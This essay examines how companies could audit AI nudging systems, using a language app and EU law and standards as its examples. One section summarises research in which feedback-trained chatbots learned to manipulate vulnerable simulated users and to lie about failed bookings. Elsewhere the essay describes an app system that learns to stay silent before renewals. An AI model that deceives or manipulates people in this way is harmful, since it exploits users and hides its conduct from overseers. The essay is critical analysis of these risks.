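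Caps on frequency, such as one reminder a day or three streak warnings in ten evenings, also have limits. The company has to count messages from all its teams together, or three teams with a cap of one each will send three. It also needs a cap on the total over several months, since one reminder a day is 365 a year. Even then, the system chooses when to send the messages, and it may send the three warnings on the evenings when a learner is most tired. A cap on messages also doesn't limit how the system orders the lessons.

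### Records and faults

A useful log entry contains the data the system had about the learner, the available options, the probability it gave to each, what it chose (even if it sent nothing), what the learner did next and which version of the model was running. Without the probabilities, an auditor can see that a learner received twelve streak warnings but not whether the system gave them a high probability or sent them as experiments. The company must also decide how long to keep the log. Several years of records of someone's evening habits are sensitive, but if the company deletes them after three months, nobody can study effects that take a year to appear.

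Health researchers have already built monitoring of this kind. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials in which a reinforcement learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt. Oralytics encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth better, and MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. Both teams checked whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts, and whether the probability of sending one stayed within set bounds. They graded a problem red if it affected participants or ruined the data, yellow if it stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green if staff only had to document it for later analysis.

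Neither algorithm broke the limits on prompts, but both systems had more mundane faults that nobody could have found by reading the prompts. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants and the change didn't reach the algorithm, which gave some people the treatment meant for others. In Oralytics, one part of the software didn't wait long enough for the algorithm's schedules and sent some participants blank ones.

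When an algorithm failed, the trials could fall back on sending prompts with a probability of 50%. This was reasonable because the researchers expected the prompts to help. A company whose nudges serve its revenue should instead send no nudges, or follow a schedule the learner chose.

Several of the same researchers write in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) that they expect many of these ideas to carry over to advertising, online education and interface testing. The ideas probably will carry over, but this kind of monitoring checks only that an algorithm works as its designers intended. It would not flag the language app's system for correctly learning to keep quiet before payments.

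### How large a holdout group has to be

The company needs a holdout group of randomly chosen users who don't receive the nudges, so that it can measure how the working system affects people. Suppose 10% of learners buy the annual plan without personalised messages, and the company wants to detect a rise to 12%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the messages do nothing, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With p at 0.11 and d at 0.02, each group needs about 3,900 people.

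Now suppose the messages affect only the 2% of learners who are vulnerable to them, perhaps because they spend impulsively. A random group has to contain about 196,000 people to include 3,900 of these learners, and the company must be able to identify them. If it can't, it will see only a rise from 10% to 10.04% among all learners.

| Effect the company wants to detect | People needed in each group |
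|---|---|
| 10% to 12% among all learners | 3,900 |
| 10% to 20% among a vulnerable 2% whom it can identify | 10,200 |
| 10% to 12% among a vulnerable 2% whom it can identify | 196,000 |
| 10% to 12% among a vulnerable 2% whom it can't identify | 9 million |

A holdout test that finds no overall effect is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Very few companies could run the test in the last row, and a small company couldn't run the one in the third row either. A standard that required holdout tests would have to accept other evidence from small companies, because their tests would be bound to find nothing.

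The company also has to decide what the holdout group gets instead. If its members get no messages, the test measures the effect of messaging. To isolate the effect of personalising, the company needs a third group that receives a fixed sequence written by designers. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that compared whole strategies in a similar way. It tested BariFit, an app for people who had had weight-loss surgery. For 120 days, some participants received a step goal every morning, while others received none about one day a week. A company could use the same design to test a cap on its own messages.

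### What to measure, and when

Selling more annual plans may be good or bad for learners, so sales can't be the only outcome measured. A month or more after the purchase, the company could ask buyers in each group whether they would make the same choice again. It could also compare refunds, total spending and time in the app. Every few months, it could ask everyone the same questions, such as how long they want to spend on Spanish each day, to detect changes in their preferences.

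People who have left the app or feel embarrassed about a purchase may not answer. Qian's team also describes SARA, an app that surveys young people about their substance use. Its researchers tested inspirational quotes and memes as ways to get responses. If a company nudges people to answer its surveys, it should not use its learning system to do so, because a system rewarded for good results could learn to favour satisfied customers. Asking about regret also misses people whose wishes the nudges have changed, so the company needs their answers from before the nudging began.

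### Withholding nudges, and finding vulnerable people

A holdout group raises an ethical objection if the nudges help, because learners who would have finished the course with a reminder may give up without one. Assigning people at random is fair to both groups while the company doesn't know whether its nudges do more good than harm, but it should end the test once the answer is clear. It also shouldn't withhold a nudge that protects people, such as a fraud warning or the football game's prompt to stop for the night, though it can compare two versions of one.

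Rotating the holdout group every three months would spread the burden but hide any effect that takes longer to build up. Perhaps the best compromise is to withhold the reminders from a small group for a year and let its members ask for them at any time. The company should still count those who ask as part of the original group, because they probably differ from the rest.

Looking for harm among vulnerable learners intrudes on their privacy, because somebody has to know who they are. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* recommends that the company identify them at registration, which means the company holds the list. Inviting volunteers and having an independent body hold the list would be less intrusive, because the company would see only the group's results. But volunteers may be more aware of their difficulties than those who don't volunteer, and so less affected. The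 company could instead watch for signs in data it already has, such as learners exceeding a spending limit they set themselves, but it would then find people only after the harm has begun.

Whichever method it uses, the company should keep the list away from the system that selects the nudges. That may not be enough, because the system can learn to recognise vulnerable people by itself.

### Simulated users

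In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen, using language models in place of real users. They repeatedly retrained a chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the users' descriptions didn't call them gullible.

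Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. The safeguards didn't work reliably either. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to lie about bookings that had failed. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but started talking people out of booking.

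An assessor can use this method by creating pairs of simulated learners who are identical except for one weakness, such as trouble resisting discounts, and comparing what the system sends them. The assessor can test thousands of simulated histories before release without putting anyone at risk. The comparison can reveal that the system treats people with that weakness differently, and roughly how.

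A simulation can't reveal a weakness that nobody built into it, and its results depend on how the simulated users behave. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a reader of recommended articles on a controversial issue, with opinions running from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If she always clicks, her opinion settles at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where x₀ is her original opinion, u₀ is the position of the articles and η is the weight of her original opinion. With η at 0.6, a reader who starts at −1 and sees only articles at 1 ends up at −0.2. But if she gradually uses the platform less, her opinion returns to −1. A company could therefore hide the drift in its test by assuming that users cut back. An auditor should ask for results under several assumptions, and for evidence of which best fits the app's real users.

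### Micro-randomised trials

A holdout test randomises people once, at the start, whereas a micro-randomised trial randomises each nudge, so the same person sometimes gets it and sometimes doesn't. HeartSteps, the walking trial mentioned earlier, worked this way for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting that the person get up and move briefly, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next half hour. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the trial had only 37 participants. The trial could be this small because each participant was randomised up to 210 times and served as their own comparison.

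In the language app, a trial like this could show whether a streak warning gets learners to start a lesson within the hour, whether it works better at 9 p.m. than at noon, and whether it still works in the second month. It could also show which nudges have no effect, so that the company could drop them.

But a micro-randomised trial is poorly suited to the effects that make a sequence different from a single nudge. Suppose thirty messages have slowly made a learner more willing to spend. She will be more willing whether or not she gets a message that evening, so comparing evenings with and without messages would show no effect. Qian and colleagues also warn that people who walk after a suggestion may walk less at other times. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health, recommends micro-randomised trials for effects over the next few hours. For effects over months, it recommends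 the SMART, which randomises people less often and measures the outcome much later.

A company could combine the methods by randomly assigning each learner once to a whole strategy, then randomising individual messages within the nudged group. The first comparison would measure the effect of the sequence, and the second would help explain that effect.

### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

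A recommender system can raise engagement by showing people what they already like or by changing their preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to tell the two apart before a company releases a new system.

The researchers first train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. The new system then recommends items to these modelled users, and the researchers track how the users' preferences change. They compare the result with two baselines, which they call "safe shifts": the preferences each person started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. To penalise unwanted changes, they train the system to choose items that people would also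 value under those two baselines.

They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The scores below measure how much users valued the items they chose:

| Preferences used to judge the items | System trained for long-term engagement | Same system with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
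| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first system did well by changing people's preferences until they enjoyed what it showed them, but they gained nothing by the standard of their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, though few companies would accept it unless they had to.

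A real company would have to estimate preferences from behaviour. When the researchers did this, they overrated the unpenalised system, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36, but they still ranked it well below the penalised one. This result is encouraging for comparing two versions of an app, but less so for setting a fixed limit.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. They designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the system, they had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices, and with real people there are no true preferences to check the estimates against. The method also can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. A learner who joined for ten minutes a day and now wants an hour may have come to love Spanish or be afraid of losing her streak, and the estimate could look the same in both cases.

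The later paper *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes an influence budget to define how much change is acceptable. At each step t, the company estimates the distance Δ(t) between the preferences it expects under its system and those it expects under a baseline. No single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ, which rules out sudden changes, and the sum of all Δ(t) may not exceed a budget B, which rules out slow changes that add up.

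This form of rule is right for a standard on sequences because it applies to the whole series. But Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure the distance, how large δ and B should be or which baseline to use. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, who would also change what a student wants. As with ethical neutrality, a company that picks its own baseline can largely determine the result. Averaging can also hide changes in what people want. If half the learners come to want more time in the app and half want less, a company that calculates the distance for all of them together may find none.

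Kanwal and Tran describe a stricter test, from later work by Carroll and others, that avoids choosing a budget. A system passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes, but it may be almost the only option that does. So no standard could yet set a defensible numerical limit on preference change. A standard could, however, require a company to ask nudged and holdout learners the same questions over time, and to publish its baseline along with the answers.

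### When to stop and when to test again

A stopping rule states in advance which results will make the company switch a system off. For example, the company might suspend personalised offers if the share of buyers who regret the annual plan is at least three percentage points higher in the nudged group than in the holdout group. If the company sets the threshold after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that keeps the system running. The rule should cover small groups as well as the average, and should name someone who can stop the system without the sales department's approval. Clinical trials often have an independent board to monitor participants' safety.

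Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the messages do nothing, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Ten checks on the same growing set of data raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. The company can require stronger evidence at each check, but it will then take longer to notice real harm. A false alarm costs the company a few weeks of extra sales, whereas a missed harm falls on the learners, so there is a good case for accepting more false alarms than a scientist would.

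Personalised systems can update too often for a company to reassess them fully each time. The Oralytics algorithm updated weekly and the MiWaves algorithm daily, and no company can run a new holdout test every day. A company could instead run automatic checks, such as the pairs of simulated learners, on routine updates and reserve the full assessment for changes to the goal, the data, the messages or the underlying language model. The automatic checks should compare each version with the last fully assessed one, because many small updates can add up to a large change that day-to-day comparisons would nearly always miss.

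### What the public documents cover

The table below compares these needs with the public description of P7008, the headings of the ISO/IEC draft and the questions in the 2023 framework. "Possibly covered" means the public text mentions a related subject under which a requirement could reasonably appear.

| Need | P7008 | ISO/IEC draft | 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some form of monitoring | Visibly covered | Visibly covered | Visibly covered |
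| Assessing the selection rule | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| Restricting goals and data | Not visible | Possibly covered | Visibly covered for data |
| Caps on frequency and exposure | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| Logs for each person | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| Holdout group | Possibly covered | Not visible | Not visible |
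| Later regret, spending, time and preferences | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Visibly covered for time and long-term effects |
| Separate checks on vulnerable groups | Not visible | Possibly covered | Visibly covered |
| Stopping rules | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| Reassessment after updates | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

Most of the entries for P7008 are based on IEEE's few words about monitoring, evaluation and unspecified artefacts. Judging by DIN's contents list, the ISO/IEC draft has about one page on monitoring mechanisms and three on mitigation strategies. One page has room for a firm requirement to follow individuals over time, but hardly enough to explain in detail how to do it.

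*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* is the most specific of the three. If an AI system sets the frequency and intensity of nudges, an ethics committee must have approved the catalogue it draws on. If a system writes its own messages, the auditor asks whether anyone checks them before and after they are sent. The company should look for anomalies often enough to intervene in time, and the committee must justify any decision to wait for more data. The company should also have procedures for both familiar and unforeseen anomalies.

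Yet most of these questions are about messages and unusual behaviour, while a sequence can do harm through ordinary messages and gradual change. The question about AI-ordered sequences is only whether a system creates them for each child. A company could answer yes and not be asked later to show what the system rewards or how one child's sequence differs from another's.

The framework also calls for experts to monitor continuously what children receive, "if only by sampling". They should sample whole histories instead of single messages. Each reminder from the language app may look acceptable on its own, and only a learner's full record for the month would show that she received none in the week before she paid.

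## What conformity would prove, and its place in EU law

If the language app's maker followed the ISO/IEC draft from beginning to end, it would want to tell its customers. It could truthfully say something like this:

> Our own staff assessed the reminder system in version 8.2 of the app against the requirements in the 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25029. They finished in October 2026. They did not assess the tutor or the prices.

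A buyer or a regulator could check every part of the statement. It names the draft and gives a version and a date, since a system retrained every week may behave differently by the time anyone reads the claim. A company that followed a draft of P7008 should offer to show the artefacts it produced.

It would be false to call an app "certified ethical AI", because the standard doesn't exist yet. Even after publication, "conforms to ISO/IEC 25029" would mean only that the company had met the standard's requirements, which may mostly be to assess, record and monitor. A conforming app could still leave learners worse off or be unlawful.

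### Who does the checking

With a self-declaration, the company itself chooses which learners to look at, decides what is adequate and writes the conclusion. Many small firms can't afford any other kind of assessment. A self-declaration has some value because a false claim of conformity could be a misleading commercial practice under EU consumer law, but readers otherwise have to trust the company.

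An employer that buys 5,000 subscriptions for its staff can write the standard into the contract, along with a right to audit the logs. Individual learners don't have that bargaining power. But the employer doesn't receive the reminders, and it may want its staff to practise more than they would like. It would probably complain about unused subscriptions sooner than about pushy messages.

Independent certification is done by a body that is not a party to the sale, although the company usually pays its fee. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists among recently published standards ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems, was still a committee draft in December 2025, according to ETUC.

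A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows that outsiders examined how a company manages AI, but they may not have examined its nudges or even opened the app. To certify the reminder system itself, a certifier would need a detailed scheme for sampling learners and rechecking the system after updates. The certifier would also work from the same standard as the company, so if the standard has no requirement about messages the system withholds, an independent auditor could miss them as easily as the company could.

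### A complete file and a harmful app

Suppose the language app has 200,000 subscribers who each pay €10 a month, and the company has completed every document a standard could plausibly require. The system's description lists both lessons and renewals as goals. The inventory includes all the messages, two psychologists have reviewed them, and the ethics committee has recorded its reasons for approving them. Each reminder carries an accurate notice. A monthly report shows that complaints are falling.

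Meanwhile, 12,000 subscribers haven't opened the app for two months, and the system has learned to send them nothing in the week before they pay. If a reminder would have led a third of them to cancel, not sending one brings in €40,000 that month from people who are getting nothing for their money. Yet no document in the file is false. The psychologists reviewed messages, and in this case there were none. The committee considered harm to a typical learner, who uses the app. Complaints fell partly because people who have forgotten a subscription don't complain about it.

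Most of the evidence that would expose this is outside the conformity file. Billing records would show how many payments came from people who had taken no lessons since their previous payment. Customer service would have refund requests, which tend to come after people see the charge on a bank statement. The product team may have a chart showing that renewals rise when reminders stop, which would also be evidence that someone at the company knew. An auditor could then ask a random sample of inactive subscribers whether they meant to keep paying. The company would pass if a standard entitled auditors to see only the documents it lists.

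### The AI Act's two bans

Keeping quiet before a payment might also be unlawful, and a complete file would be no defence. The strictest EU rules on influence by AI are two bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. A regulator has to establish every element of a ban:

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
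|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Aim or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
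| Decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate element |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, either actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another, either actual or reasonably likely |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help companies and authorities interpret these elements. The Commission approved the draft on 4 February 2025, and the online collection Deceptive Patterns dates the document 29 July. The guidelines are meant to make enforcement consistent across the EU, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, but courts can still interpret the Act differently.

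*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that the ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended it. The language app's maker therefore couldn't avoid the ban by proving that the system came up with the silence on its own. FPF adds that complying with other laws, such as the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act's bans. A company might offer its records under ISO/IEC 25029 for the same purpose, but no regulator would have to accept them as proof.

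Withholding reminders fits some elements better than others. An AI system controls the reminders, and a learner can't notice one that was never sent. Whether withholding a message counts as a manipulative "technique" is open to argument, and someone who has forgotten her subscription arguably hasn't made a decision. Harm is the weakest element, since €10 is not a significant loss for most people. A regulator could treat the 12,000 inactive subscribers as a group, but it would have to persuade a court that many trivial losses add up to a significant one.

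Suppose instead that the system learns to offer a €600 lifetime plan, payable in instalments, to learners who have recently missed payments. Offering it exploits their economic situation, which the second ban covers, and €600 could seriously harm someone already in debt. The second ban doesn't cover a tendency to buy on impulse unless it stems from age, disability or the person's circumstances. The bans are therefore likely to prohibit only the worst things a subscription app might do.

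### Consumer law and deceptive interfaces

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) has a lower threshold because it doesn't require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Misleading and aggressive practices are unfair if they are likely to lead the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as a false claim that an offer is about to end. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test is its effect on the average member of that group.

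*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) counts continuing to use a service, as well as buying, as a transactional decision, under an interpretation that has developed over the years. An AI tutor that answers a goodbye with a plea to stay could therefore come under the directive even if the learner buys nothing.

The company's silence before renewal is harder to classify. A learner could call it a misleading omission because she needed the information then. The company would reply that it told her about automatic renewal when she signed up. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a page tracking the planned law, reports that the Commission's review found faults including weak enforcement and this kind of uncertainty.

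The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds little here. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. An online platform publishes what its users post, so a large public forum for learners could qualify, but an app that only sells lessons doesn't. Even for a platform, Article 25 excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. Those practices include most of the ways an app might press someone to subscribe.

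### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to close that gap. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the UCPD and move its substance into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. It would also add new rules on dark patterns, addictive design, personalisation and subscriptions. Article 10 would ban all traders, not only platforms, from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An annex would list banned designs, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

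The subscription rules are the most relevant to the language app. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent*, explains that Article 20 would require a company to remind a customer before a free trial became a paid contract and to get her active acceptance. Separate articles cover reminders for automatic renewals and ways to end a contract. If renewal reminders become compulsory, the company will have to send them even if its system has learned that it earns more without them. The system might then send them when customers are unlikely to read them, such as at three in the morning. Article 29 could apply to that, because Sibony and colleagues list it as a ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules.

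The provisions on vulnerable people are weaker. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to process more data to find out. Companies would therefore be less likely to fall under the ban if they didn't identify their vulnerable users, although *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* recommends that they do. A nudging standard could help by requiring companies to check whether their users are vulnerable.

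The proposal also has critics who want it to go further. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of it but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a group that campaigned for stricter rules. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, had argued in May that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a list of banned designs will always lag a little behind new ones, because companies will still have the same reason to invent them.

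Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, reports that a separate enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover. Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position when the proposal appeared. The new rules would apply only 12 months after they entered into force, and the UCPD remains the law until then.

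For the language app, the position in December 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Practice | AI Act bans | UCPD | Digital Fairness Act, if adopted as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon with a false ten-minute deadline | Deceptive, but the harm is probably too small | Banned | Banned |
| No reminder before renewal | Unlikely to apply | Arguable | Rules on renewal reminders |
| Seven taps to cancel | Not covered if designers fixed the steps | Possibly an aggressive practice | Rules on ending contracts |
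| Free trial that turns into a paid plan | Not covered if it is the same for everyone | Lawful if the terms are clear | Reminder and active acceptance required |
| Tutor's plea after a goodbye | Only if significant harm is likely | Arguable | Possibly covered by Article 10 |
| €600 plan aimed at learners in debt | Could well apply | Strong case | Possibly covered by Article 10 |

### Presumption of conformity

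None of this law refers to ISO/IEC 25029 or P7008, and only a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal brings a presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai describe that presumption as a shift in the burden of evidence. A company must still obey the law, but it can point to a method that the Commission has already examined instead of justifying its own in detail.

The process begins with a request from the Commission. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the ten subjects in the draft request for the AI Act from December 2022:

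1. Risk management
2. Quality and governance of data sets
3. Record-keeping and automatic logs
4. Transparency and information for users
5. Human oversight
6. Accuracy
7. Robustness
8. Cybersecurity
9. Quality management
10. Conformity assessment

Nudging isn't on the list, although a nudging standard could touch on several of these subjects. A candidate standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to legal provisions, and the Commission checks whether the text is good enough. In late 2025 the Commission sent the cybersecurity draft back for improvements, and the drafters began rewriting it. An international standard on a requested subject may also fall short. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all of the AI Act's quality management requirements, so JTC 21 wrote a separate European draft, prEN 18286.

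A company that follows ISO/IEC 25029 gets no presumption that it complies with EU law. The Estonian record for the draft, ISO/IEC (2026), still listed no directive or regulation in July 2026. For the presumption to apply, the Commission would have to make or amend a request, and the EU would have to cite the finished standard.

A citation under the AI Act wouldn't help the language app much anyway. The requested standards support the requirements for high-risk systems, while the bans on manipulation are in a different part of the Act. A language app for consumers isn't normally high-risk, though one that schools used to grade pupils could be. The UCPD, which is more relevant to the app, has no system of harmonised standards.

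The standard could still be useful without a citation. In privacy law, France's data protection authority, quoted by Ho-Dac, says that ISO/IEC 27701 is not a GDPR certification but represents the state of the art and lets organisations demonstrate an active approach to protecting data. A consumer authority could one day treat ISO/IEC 25029 the same way. A company that had followed it would then have better evidence of professional diligence, and one that had ignored it might have to explain why.

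### Who gets to decide

Even an optional standard can settle ethical questions. If the committee behind ISO/IEC 25029 lets companies choose their own baseline for ethical neutrality, thousands may do so. Ho-Dac, a volunteer on France's AI standards committee, objects that standards bodies are private organisations, that no parliament debates their texts, and that large international companies dominate the drafting.

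Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, reaches similar conclusions. Large companies can send teams, whereas academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money. Gornet also finds that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping requirements general, so the standards end up repeating the ethics charters they were supposed to make practical. "Ethical neutrality" could easily remain just as general, because a company and a consumer group can both vote for it as long as no one specifies how much lost time or money counts as neutral.

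Time pressure can make participation harder. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group to finish six late drafts for the AI Act. They also let standards skip the final vote after a successful public enquiry, with comments from the enquiry left for the committee to address in the next edition. A consumer group that objected to a requirement could therefore see it published unchanged. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and said the enquiry would stay open to everyone. ETUC reported that some JTC 21 experts were worried. The European Ombudswoman had already opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards.

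These measures were for the AI Act's standards, but in September 2025 the same bodies also postponed new JTC 21 projects outside the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete. This would have delayed a European standard on nudging in retail or education.

Access is also a problem, because readers normally have to pay for standards. Gornet reports that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but ISO/IEC 25029 isn't a harmonised standard, so that reasoning is much less help to someone who wants to read it. Drafts can be easier to see than finished texts; Estonia's standards body, for example, lets people view them in its commenting portal. But a learner who wants to know in 2028 whether the app meets the finished standard may have to buy a copy.

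In defence of standards, Bisconti and Galisai argue that without them every company would invent its own proof and assessors would struggle to compare the evidence. Shared definitions alone would help with nudging, where one company counts a coupon as a nudge and another doesn't. Even vague requirements can be useful if they force a company to keep records. Suppose the language app's committee wrote down that the app stops sending reminders before payments and decided to leave them off. A regulator could use that record against the company, and a large customer could use it to end a contract.

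The same defence applies to value choices. Somebody has to decide how to assess a nudge, and if no committee does, each company will decide privately. A public draft at least gives outsiders something to criticise. Gornet's own remedy is to write more specific standards for particular uses, rather than to have none. This seems right for nudging, because people could argue much more productively about a limit on late-night offers to teenagers than about neutrality in general.

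JTC 21 has also worked to include people from outside industry. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, and attendees included representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses and children's rights groups. A task group surveys members and proposes ways to broaden participation. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, has produced a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects people's rights. These groups can now read drafts and object before publication, though attending doesn't mean they have influence.

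However, the ISO/IEC committee, SC 42, is now mainly responsible for the nudging text. According to the documents from its October 2025 meeting in Sydney, the committee accepted the draft on AI-enhanced nudging, with comments. ETUC's newsletter relied on those documents because none of its contributors could attend in person.
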